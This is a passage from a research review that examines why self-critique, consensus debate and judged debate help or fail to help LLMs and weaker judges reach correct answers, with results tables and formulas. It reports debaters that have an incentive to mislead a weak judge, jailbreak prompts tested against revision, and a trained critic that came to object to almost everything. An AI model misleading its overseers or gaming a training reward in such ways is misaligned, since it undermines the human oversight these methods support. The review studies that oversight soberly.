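Some of this agreement follows from the experiment's design. In each round, the model saw only the question and its latest answer, so its rates for any one question could not change from round to round. The rates for a whole test can change because questions differ. Yang and colleagues found them nearly constant for Llama3-8B, but they may not be elsewhere.

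For example, suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and a model starts with an accuracy of 0.60 on both. In each round, it keeps all its right answers on easy questions and corrects 40% of the wrong ones. On hard questions, it changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects none. The overall rates of keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones in the first round are again 0.95 and 0.20, and accuracy rises to 0.65. But accuracy peaks at about 0.68 in the third round and then declines towards 0.50, as the model approaches getting every easy question right and every hard one wrong. The formula predicts a steady rise to 0.80.

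Li's results for DeepSeek are weak evidence of such differences between questions. If the model had kept fixing 16.7% of its remaining errors each round and retained every correction, it would have fixed about 42% of its original errors in three rounds. It fixed 20%, although the sample was small and the repeated procedure used a different prompt.

Yang and colleagues write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", because the limits they measured were not very high. That conclusion depends on the rates for their models, tasks and prompts. The same formula gives a limit of 100% with Claude Haiku 4.5's rates on SAT.

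The formula describes how gains accumulate but doesn't explain them, because it takes both rates as given. A model that ignores its first answer and tries again has a keep rate and a repair rate both equal to its usual accuracy, so it gains nothing. The checker described earlier has a keep rate of 0.96 and a repair rate of 0.42, which give a limit of 0.91. A model that received test results or a correction from a better-informed model could have the same two rates, and its accuracy would follow the same curve for a different reason.

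## Must the critic oppose, and must it know more than the judge?

A model that reviews its own draft has no opponent and gets no new information about the problem. Judged debate often gives the judge both an opponent's objections and new information, so a gain from debate doesn't show which of them mattered. Several experiments have separated the two effects, either by showing the judge all the evidence or by letting the critic agree.

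### When the judge can see everything

Khan and colleagues' debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. In three tasks, only the debaters and consultants saw a source text. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as they did. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and up to four models of different strengths acted as judges.

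When the text was hidden, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than unaided. But all the judges did best when they could read the text. This fits the information view, since the evidence helped them more than arguments about it.

On the five text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy but was little or no better than the judge answering alone. Among the judges, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B did worse, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates. They also suspect ordinary training prepares models better for answering questions than for judging debates.

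Even debate's advantage over consultancy depends on making the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. In a second analysis, the consultant or one of the debaters argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of task. Judges were then more accurate with consultancy than with debate when the text was hidden. When nothing was hidden, the strongest judge did about equally well with either, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy.

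Debate did have one clear benefit in that analysis. When the chosen answer was wrong, judges rejected it much more often if an opponent had argued against it, though they also rejected more right answers. That tradeoff could be worthwhile in training, where rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

Letting the debaters reply to each other seems to have added little, since three-round debates were no more accurate than one-round debates, in which neither side replies. Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 about formal logic, the judge had made a logical error, and the honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. As Irving and colleagues' theory predicts, the false claims were open to attack, but the judge failed to check the attacks.

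### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues dropped the requirement that the critic oppose the proposer. The proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution. The critic, a second copy of the same model, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. For programming problems, the prompt describes the exchange as a collaborative review in which both can win. A weaker model sees the whole problem and judges whether the solution is right. The consultancy baseline has no critic, and the proposer defends its own solution. Neither procedure therefore forces a model to defend an answer it thinks is wrong.

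They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which asks the solver to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. They scored the judges with macro-F1. A judge sorts solutions into two classes, right and wrong, and gets a score for each class:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

$TP$ is the number of solutions the judge correctly puts in the class, $FP$ the number it wrongly puts there, and $FN$ the number it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, right and wrong solutions. Suppose 70 solutions are right and 30 are wrong. A judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41 because its F1 on the wrong solutions is zero. A judge that accepts 65 of the right solutions and rejects 18 of the wrong ones has a macro-F1 of 0.78.

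The table gives the gain from debate over consultancy in points (hundredths) of macro-F1. The critic's lead, calculated from the published error rates, is the critic's macro-F1 minus that of a judge who sees only the solution. The last two columns show how often judges did some checking of their own when they reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters → judge | Task | Gain from debate | Critic's lead | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
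|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +19 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +16 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +12 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −6 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +1 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and had no clear effect in the other two, although those results don't rule out gains of up to about three to five points. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more robust estimate.

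A judge's macro-F1 can rise just because the judge becomes less lenient. In the example above, a judge that flips a coin would score 0.48, more than one that accepts everything, though neither can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. But the three gains were real, because the share of verdicts that wrongly accepted a solution fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and wrongful rejections did not rise.

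Elasky and colleagues conclude that, for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the criticism instead of just repeating it. In one successful debate, the critic argued that a program accepted some impossible inputs. The judge made up a new input, traced the program on it and found that the output was wrong. In a failed debate, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that a program gave the wrong output for an input of zero. The judge dismissed the warning, saying incorrectly that the program had a special case for zero.

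They caution that their rule is only a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. The two conditions held together in three pairings and failed together in two, so the results can't show whether both are necessary. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models. Another model, Claude Opus, labeled whether a judge had done its own checking, and no human verified those labels.

The checking may also matter less than it seems. In the three successful pairings, judges who had seen the critic's opinion scored within three points of the critic, as they would have by copying that opinion. If they did copy it, a developer who trusted the critic could use its verdicts directly, without a judge.

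In a more direct test, Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had done the debating, judged the same debates in place of Qwen3.5-35B. Macro-F1 with debate stayed at about 0.84, but with consultancy it rose from 0.69 to 0.81. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, and with the simpler prompt it was only 1.9, which could be due to chance. Debate therefore helps less when the judge can already assess solutions well by itself.

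The critic's opening statement helped even this stronger judge, raising its score by 4.6 or 5.7 points, depending on the prompt, compared with seeing only the solution. Critic and judge were now the same model looking at the same problem, so a critic can help without knowing anything the judge doesn't. The critic may have done a check that the judge skipped. This result supports the checking view over the information view, though the gain may also reflect the extra computation.

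A critic can also be useful without objecting. When Opus 4.5 judged puzzle solutions without a critic's opinion, it rejected many correct ones. When it also saw the critic's opinion, it accepted correct solutions 33 percentage points more often and wrong ones 8.5 points more often. In this pairing, the critic helped mainly by agreeing with the solution, which the contest view doesn't explain.

Removing the later speeches had no measurable effect on macro-F1 in any pairing. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding more text from the proposer's side didn't produce the gain that a critic did. In two programming pairings, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant that solved the problem independently and defended its own answer. This made no clear difference in one and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points in the other.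 Nearly all of the gain therefore came from one independent review. Rebuttals could still be useful in training, which Elasky and colleagues didn't test.

### Competing, agreeing and cooperating

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen and colleagues compared competitive, consensus and collaborative debate on the task of finding errors in GPT-4's responses. The collaborative debaters supplied missing evidence, conceded good points, looked for weaknesses in their own claims and stated their confidence. They debated only when their opening verdicts differed.

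The table gives F2 scores averaged over ten runs. F2 is a version of F1 that gives extra weight to finding every error. In setups with a judge, the judge was the same model as the first debater.

| Debaters | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
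| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate scored 10 to 38 points below the better model alone. Collaborative debate scored highest of the three procedures for every pair of models, but GPT-4o-mini scored higher alone than in collaborative debate with the much weaker Mistral Small.

The use of F2 favors collaborative debate. If 60% of responses were faulty, a model that flagged every response would get an F2 of 88. The differences are much smaller under F1, which gives equal weight to missed errors and false alarms. In a single run with the first pair, F1 was 76.3 for collaborative debate, 76.1 for consensus debate, 74.9 for GPT-4o-mini alone and 60.1 for competitive debate. This is strong evidence that competition hurt performance on this task, but weak evidence that collaborating is better than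 seeking consensus.

The harm from competition depended on the judge. In single runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama as debaters, competitive debate had an F2 score of 56.4 when GPT-4o-mini judged and 80.2 when Llama did. Collaborative debate scored about 86 with either judge. Competitive debate therefore seems harder to judge, because each side has a reason to mislead the judge.

The collaborative and competitive procedures differed in more than their incentives. The collaborative procedure skipped debate when the opening verdicts matched. When Chen and colleagues gave competitive debate the same rule, it improved but still scored lower, so the rule does not explain the whole difference. The collaborative prompts also told debaters to check quotations and examine their own claims, and either instruction could help without any change in incentives.

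With token use matched at about 14,700 per response, collaborative debate also beat a vote among 14 answers from GPT-4o-mini and a similar vote from Llama. Votes that pooled both models' answers levelled off at an F2 of about 82, and collaborative debate still scored higher than a vote using 28 model calls. On this task, the exchange between models improved results in a way that more votes did not. Because the models were different, they may have supplied evidence the other had missed, checked each other's claims, or both.

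The advantage didn't clearly extend to mathematics. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 16 model calls, collaborative debate scored 90.6% on GSM8K and Qwen alone scored 90.8%. On a harder set of 30 competition problems, collaborative debate solved six and Qwen alone solved four, but that difference is too small to mean much.

### Letting the disputants settle it

A collaborative procedure can go further and let the models resolve their disagreement before the judge rules. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this approach from human mediation. Two models that have given different answers look for the premise or step that causes their disagreement (the crux). In each round, a model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker judge then reads the exchange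 and answers the question.

The test paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, on 620 very hard multiple-choice questions that exactly one model in the pair got right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right about 20% of the time without help. On average, they were right 49.2% of the time after a debate in which neither side could change its answer, and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. The average improvement over debate was 4.3 points with the first pair and 21.3 with the second.

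The weak judges scored 57.0% when two consultants argued for opposing answers without reading each other's arguments. They scored lower in debate, where the models defended the same two answers but also attacked each other's arguments. This is evidence against the contest view, at least for judges who can't assess the attacks.

Disagreement resolution mostly bypassed the judge. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers in the adoption figures that Jiang and colleagues report. The two stronger models therefore had to check the arguments themselves, and the judge had no real power to correct them when they agreed on a wrong answer. The procedure also did slightly worse than always trusting the better model of each pair, which would have scored 64.6% without any exchange. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on both models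 being truth-seeking, whereas Irving and colleagues designed debate to supervise models that might not be.

The procedure helped most when the judge was weak. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges on each benchmark, but trailed debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. A longer dispute may give a capable judge useful information that it would miss if the debaters agreed early. These averages come from only one pair of models and three benchmarks, so they are weak evidence of a general pattern.

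### People and models as judges

Those studies used weaker models as stand-ins for people, but people may respond to debate differently. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested both people and models, in five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with models. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements, ten for each of ten topics. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported early research. Two debaters each defended one statement over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

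Each participant judged one pair before and after a single session. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the nine-point difference between their final scores.

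Another group answered a question about a different aspect of the topic after the debate, to test whether the correction carried over. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate, but this was not clearly better than guessing. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it, when Carro and colleagues combined people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones. Letting people discuss the debate did not add to this gain.

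Results for model judges varied widely. The first two columns below show accuracy without any instructions about what to believe. For the last two, the prompt gave the model a general view of the topic that was true in half the cases and false in the rest.

| Judge | Own beliefs: before | Own beliefs: after | Assigned beliefs: before | Assigned beliefs: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
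| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 52.3 | 50.8 |

Only three of the gains were statistically significant: GPT-5.2 with its own beliefs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with assigned beliefs. Among the smaller open models, debate never produced a significant gain, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is too sweeping, because some models did correct their judgements in some conditions.

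The comparison with people is also uneven. Most of the larger models could already identify the true statement, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. Assigning beliefs doesn't fully solve this problem, because a model told to hold a false view may still be able to identify which statement is true. The prompt also told the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise that view if the arguments were good enough, so a failure to improve could reflect the first instruction rather than unpersuasive arguments.

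Panels of model judges gave mixed evidence on whether true claims are easier to defend. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but adopted the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven drawn from several models, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted the right answer 27.8% of the time. Each judge in these panels also had a different persona, so the difference may not be due to the models alone. But the results for identical copies suggest that discussion doesn't reliably favour the truth when every judge reasons the same way.

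Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. This would explain why people improved on unfamiliar topics and why Khan and colleagues' model judges improved when they couldn't see the story. It doesn't explain Gemma's 25-point loss, since Gemma read the same arguments as the other judges. Gemma may have been unable to tell good arguments from bad ones, so a judge may need some skill at checking arguments before new information helps.

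## Can one theory account for all the gains?

A theory of all the gains would have to describe self-critique, consensus debate and judged debate in the same terms. It would also have to predict failures, such as GPT-4's drop in accuracy when it revised its answers to school mathematics problems. To predict results in advance, it should use quantities that researchers can measure before they run the method.

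None of the five explanations meets this standard alone. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study couldn't see the story, so voting or checking among themselves would not have told them what was in it. The models that corrected their own solutions to SAT problems had neither an opponent nor outside information. A few published theories are more general.

### Inference about a hidden concept

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that debate is more likely to reach the right answer than a vote on the agents' opening answers. They start from the same formula as Estornell and Liu, in which agents infer a hidden concept from the question and from one another's answers, though Estornell and Liu used it to show how copies of a model entrench a shared mistake.

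Their theorem assumes that the true concept produces right answers more often than any false concept does, that the question fits the true concept best, and that no agent rules any concept out. It also assumes that the agents' answers are independent once the concept is fixed, and that at least one opening answer fits the true concept better than it fits any false one.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* finds this theorem compatible with Choi and colleagues' proof that exchanging answers leaves expected accuracy unchanged. Debate doesn't change expected accuracy when each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, but it helps when something breaks that symmetry. The simplest example is a correct seed.

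But a seed isn't enough to raise expected accuracy. In the counting model, an agent with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. If it reads five wrong answers, that belief falls to 0.3. If one of the five is right, it falls to 0.4. The agent does better with a seed than without one, as Hu and colleagues prove in their first theorem, but worse than before the exchange. Groups of five such agents have a seed 99% of the time, yet the exchange doesn't change their expected accuracy.

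Hu and colleagues infer "better than in the previous round" from "better than without a seed", which doesn't follow. Their own formula gives a counterexample. In the earlier case of 25 copies that gave the true concept a weight of 0.4, about 11 answered correctly at first, but one exchange roughly halved each copy's accuracy. That case would satisfy every assumption of the theorem if, for example, the question favoured the true concept by 3 to 2 and the copies' prior beliefs favoured the false one by 9 to 4.

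The two theorems therefore make different assumptions about whether the exchange favours right answers on average. Choi and colleagues assume it doesn't, while Hu and colleagues in effect assume it does by letting belief in the true concept grow in every round. Liu and colleagues' version of the counting model covers both cases by adding extra counts from private critique, but they could only infer the number of extra counts from debates they had already run.

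The proof also understates the accuracy of voting. The opening vote can be more accurate than the average agent, and the gap can grow with the size of the group, as in the earlier example of voters who are each right 60% of the time. In the proof, the two are about equally accurate, apart from an error that is supposed to vanish in large groups. Because of this gap, a debate could make the average agent much more accurate and still not beat the opening vote.

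In Hu and colleagues' experiments, seven copies of a model debated for up to ten rounds on six benchmarks, most of which involved judging answers. Debate beat voting in 15 of 22 comparisons, tied in one and lost in six. Most of the differences were small compared with their margins of error, and a ten-round debate uses at least ten times as many responses as voting. The largest difference favored voting, which scored 81.8% to debate's 74.0% when Llama-3.1-8B had to say whether statements about sports were plausible. Hu and colleagues suggest that debate adds little on simple tasks where agents already agree, which could explain a tie but not a loss of nearly eight points.

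They also found that after two rounds on one benchmark, groups tended to have either all seven agents right or all seven wrong. This fits the formula, which strengthens whichever concept is ahead, but not the claim that a seed is enough. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* avoids some of the failures by having a lead model answer alone and consult another model only when it seems unsure. If the lead model is unsure on a share $u$ of questions, its theorem puts the gain over a single answer at

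$$u\,\rho\,\delta$$

or more, where $\rho$ is the chance that a consulted model supplies a correct seed and $\delta$ is the least that a seed adds to accuracy. If the lead model is unsure on 30% of questions, $\rho$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.2, the gain is at least three points. Researchers can measure $u$ in advance from the probabilities the model gives to the words in its answer. But the theorem assumes that seeds help and that consulting does no harm without one, which is most of what a theory of debate has to explain.

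*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) concludes more cautiously from the same formula that varied answers can strengthen a correct hypothesis and correlated ones can entrench a shared error. This covers both gains and losses in consensus debate. It doesn't extend to judged debate, because the formula treats every answer as an honest attempt, and a debater may be assigned to defend a wrong one. In tests by Hu and colleagues using Gemini 2.0 Flash, an adversarial debate with a judge scored below voting on all five benchmarks.

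### Information the reader lacks

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* offers a condition that applies to any message, whether it comes from a critic, a peer or a debater. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $X_0$ what the judge already has, and $M$ the messages. The messages can help an ideal judge only if

$$I(Y;M \mid X_0) > 0,$$

which means that they reduce the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the judge has made full use of $X_0$.

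Even when the messages carry information, the verdict may not improve. Suppose the judge is 90% sure of an answer, and the messages will either raise this to 95% or lower it to 80%. The judge gives the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong as often as it would be without the messages. Chen and colleagues state that collaborative debate lowers the probability of error whenever its messages carry information, but that is true only if the messages sometimes reverse the verdict.

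Real judges can gain even when the condition fails, because their computing power is limited. An ideal judge already knows the factors of 8,051, so it learns nothing from the message "8,051 = 83 × 97", but a person who reads it is saved several minutes of searching. A critique of a faulty proof can help in the same way, even if the critic and the reader are copies of the same model.

A theorist could rewrite the condition for limited readers so that a message counts as helpful if it lets the particular reader answer more accurately. This version would cover every method, but only by restating the result. A researcher could test whether a message meets it only by showing the message to the reader and checking whether the reader's answers become more accurate.

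The broadest published claim also relies on information theory. Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, considers closed systems, in which each round of reasoning depends only on the output of the round before. If $E$ is the evidence and $O^t$ the output of round $t$, the data-processing inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[I(E;O^{t+1})] \le \mathbb{E}[I(E;O^t)],$$

so on average the outputs can only lose information about the evidence. Shin conjectures that the bound applies to every closed method of reasoning, of which debate among copies is one example.

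The theory concerns whether the evidence supports the reasoning, and Shin doesn't claim that debate never improves accuracy. In one test on scientific claims, debate kept 88% of the baseline's accuracy, while a score for how well the evidence supported the response fell by 43%. In debates that ended in a majority vote, the score fell to 1.7% of the baseline, perhaps partly because a bare verdict contains little reasoning to score. Human raters barely agreed about how well the evidence supported the reasoning, so their ratings aren't a firm standard for checking the score.

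The bound also doesn't apply to many debates. In the standard design that Choi and colleagues describe, agents receive the original question again in every round. If that prompt includes the evidence, they can reread it, so the system isn't closed. Where the bound applies, it limits what an ideal reader could recover from the outputs, but it doesn't predict whether a real model's answers will get better or worse. Shin's theory therefore gives a general explanation of one kind of loss but doesn't explain the gains.

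### Learning from critiques in the prompt

Language models can learn a pattern from examples in a prompt without changing their weights, an ability called in-context learning. *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to self-critique. It treats each earlier draft and its critique as an example with a question, a response and a score. The model then learns from the scores which responses to move towards.

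They prove that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can have weights that make it do this. As it processes the prompt, it carries out the equivalent of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a model. Their proof uses a simplified task in which a response is a list of numbers. With two responses, one step changes the current guess $g$ to

$$g' = g + 2\eta\,(y_{\text{better}} - \bar{y}),$$

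where $y_{\text{better}}$ is the response with the higher score, $\bar{y}$ is an average of the two that gives more weight to the one nearer the guess, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Suppose the responses are 10 and 6, which average 8, the guess is also 8, and $\eta$ is 0.25. The guess moves to 9 if the critic prefers 10 and to 7 if it prefers 6. It moves just as far when the critic is wrong as when the critic is right, so whether revision helps depends on the critic's accuracy.

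This prediction can be tested because researchers can measure a critic's accuracy before any revision. Wang and colleagues tested it on questions designed to reveal social bias. Across nine kinds of bias, the small model Vicuna-7b gained more from revision where its checks were more accurate. When they added random errors to correct critiques, the benefit shrank. The model improved for up to three rounds with correct critiques, but started to get worse after about one round with its own.

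They also had models check their responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Vicuna-7b's checks were almost always right, and revision cut the success rate of one attack from 95% to 1% and of another from 91% to 29%. These prompts all asked for something harmful, so a model that refused every request would have done even better. The result shows a high repair rate but doesn't measure the keep rate.

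Improvement depends on more than the critic's accuracy. The smallest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did not improve even with correct critiques. Critiques in words also worked much better than numerical scores, but the theory includes only scores. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

The theory covers critiques from people, programs or other models, so it could describe how a solver revises after reading a critic's objection. But in consensus debate, the answers usually have no scores, and each agent has to judge which are good. The theory takes the scores as given, so it doesn't explain how a model that has just made a mistake can recognise a better answer.

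### How models take up a proposed answer

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, come closer to a general law. They study what happens when a model that already leans towards some answer receives a proposed answer from a tool, a document, a user or another model. Let $q$ be the model's probabilities before the message and $p$ its probabilities afterwards. For the proposed answer $v$ and any other answer $y$,

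$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \phi,$$

where $w$ is the weight the model gives to its earlier view and $\phi$ is the push from the message. An ideal Bayesian reader has a $w$ of 1. In arithmetic, the models' weights were between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave up their earlier views too easily.

One of their examples is 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. Suppose a model initially gives 127 eight times the probability of 137 and eighty times that of 138, that $w$ is 0.4, and that a message multiplies the odds of the answer it proposes by five. If the message proposes 137, that answer becomes about 2.2 times as likely as 127. If the message proposes 138, the model still gives 127 a slightly higher probability. With a $w$ of 1, 127 would remain the more likely answer in both cases.

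Models are therefore most easily misled by errors they were already likely to make, and copies of a model are especially likely to propose those errors to one another. Kawada and Kellis confirmed this pattern in more than ten million trials with twelve models. They also found that the same evidence can improve a weak model and harm a strong one.

The same proposals can help a weaker model and hurt a stronger one. Suppose 70% of proposals are right, and a model adopts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that it otherwise keeps its own answer, and that its errors are unrelated to those in the proposals. A model that starts at 50% accuracy will rise to 72.5%, while one that starts at 90% will fall to about 80%. Researchers could measure all of these rates before running a debate.

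The trials also show that the ability to check answers doesn't fully explain the gains, because a model must also use the result of its check. Kawada and Kellis measured separately how often models judged a proposed answer correctly and how often they adopted it. On some logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. The checks and the final answers came from separate trials, so this doesn't show that models ignore a written critique. It may even help explain why critique works, since a critique puts the result of the check into the prompt.

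The law is limited as a theory of debate because its weights depend on both the model and the subject, so researchers would have to measure them again for each new combination. It describes how a model responds to a proposed answer, not how a critic finds an error. It also has no term for new reasoning, so it can't account for the debates in which every copy started with a wrong answer and the group worked out the right one.

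### What sets the keep and repair rates

The keep rate and the repair rate apply to all three methods. In judged debate, they compare the judge's verdicts before and after reading the arguments. Yang and colleagues use the rates to predict later rounds of self-critique, but they first have to run one round and mark the answers. They tested this only without outside feedback, and acknowledge that real self-correction may be much more complex. The rates are less likely to stay constant in consensus debate, where an agent is more likely to give up a right answer when few others share it.

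It helps to split each rate in two:

$$\text{repair rate} = A_{+}U_{+}, \qquad 1 - \text{keep rate} = A_{-}U_{-}.$$

When the current answer is wrong, $A_+$ is the probability that the right answer comes up during the round, either from another model or from the reader's own second attempt, and $U_+$ is the probability that the reader then adopts it. When the current answer is right, $A_-$ and $U_-$ are the corresponding probabilities for a wrong answer.

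A repair rate of 0.20 could mean that the right answer comes up 25% of the time and the reader adopts it in 80% of those cases, or that it comes up 80% of the time and the reader adopts it in 25%. In the first case, a model with different knowledge might help. In the second, more proposals would do little good, because the reader needs to get better at recognising right answers.

The five explanations concern different parts of this process. The table is this report's own synthesis of the evidence.

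| Explanation | Self-critique | Consensus debate | Judged debate | What it leaves out | Rate it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many answers and a vote | Gains that several fresh drafts would also give | Most gains among copies of a model | Gains from combining several judges' verdicts | Critics that help when extra votes don't | Both, in favour of the most common answer |
| Checking is easier than producing | Gains on puzzles, and weak results on facts | Recovery of right answers held by a minority | Gains when the judge can test an objection | Errors the model repeats when it checks | Both |
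| Other models' information and different errors | Gains only if feedback comes from outside | Gains from partners with different knowledge | Gains when the judge can't see the source | Gains among copies with the same prompt | Mainly repair |
| A contest favours true claims | Nothing, since there is no opponent | Little, since agents rarely compete | Rejection of wrong answers that an opponent attacks | Critics that help by agreeing | The judge's repair rate, sometimes at the cost of the keep rate |
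| Dialogue brings out unused abilities | Corrections after a prompt such as "Wait" | Errors that copies notice only in others' text | Checks that a judge would otherwise skip | Right answers lost through needless doubt | Mainly repair, sometimes at the cost of the keep rate |

Splitting the rates isn't enough for a theory, which must also predict the four probabilities. Kawada and Kellis's law may predict how often a reader adopts an answer, and the participants' accuracy and shared errors give some idea of which answers will come up. A fair test would measure these on one set of questions, use them to predict the keep and repair rates for self-critique, consensus debate and judged debate on another set, and only then run the methods.

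Such predictions would be hardest to make when debate is used for training, because training changes what the participants write. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 came to object to almost everything, so anyone relying on measurements from before training would have badly underestimated how often the judge would read an objection to a correct answer.
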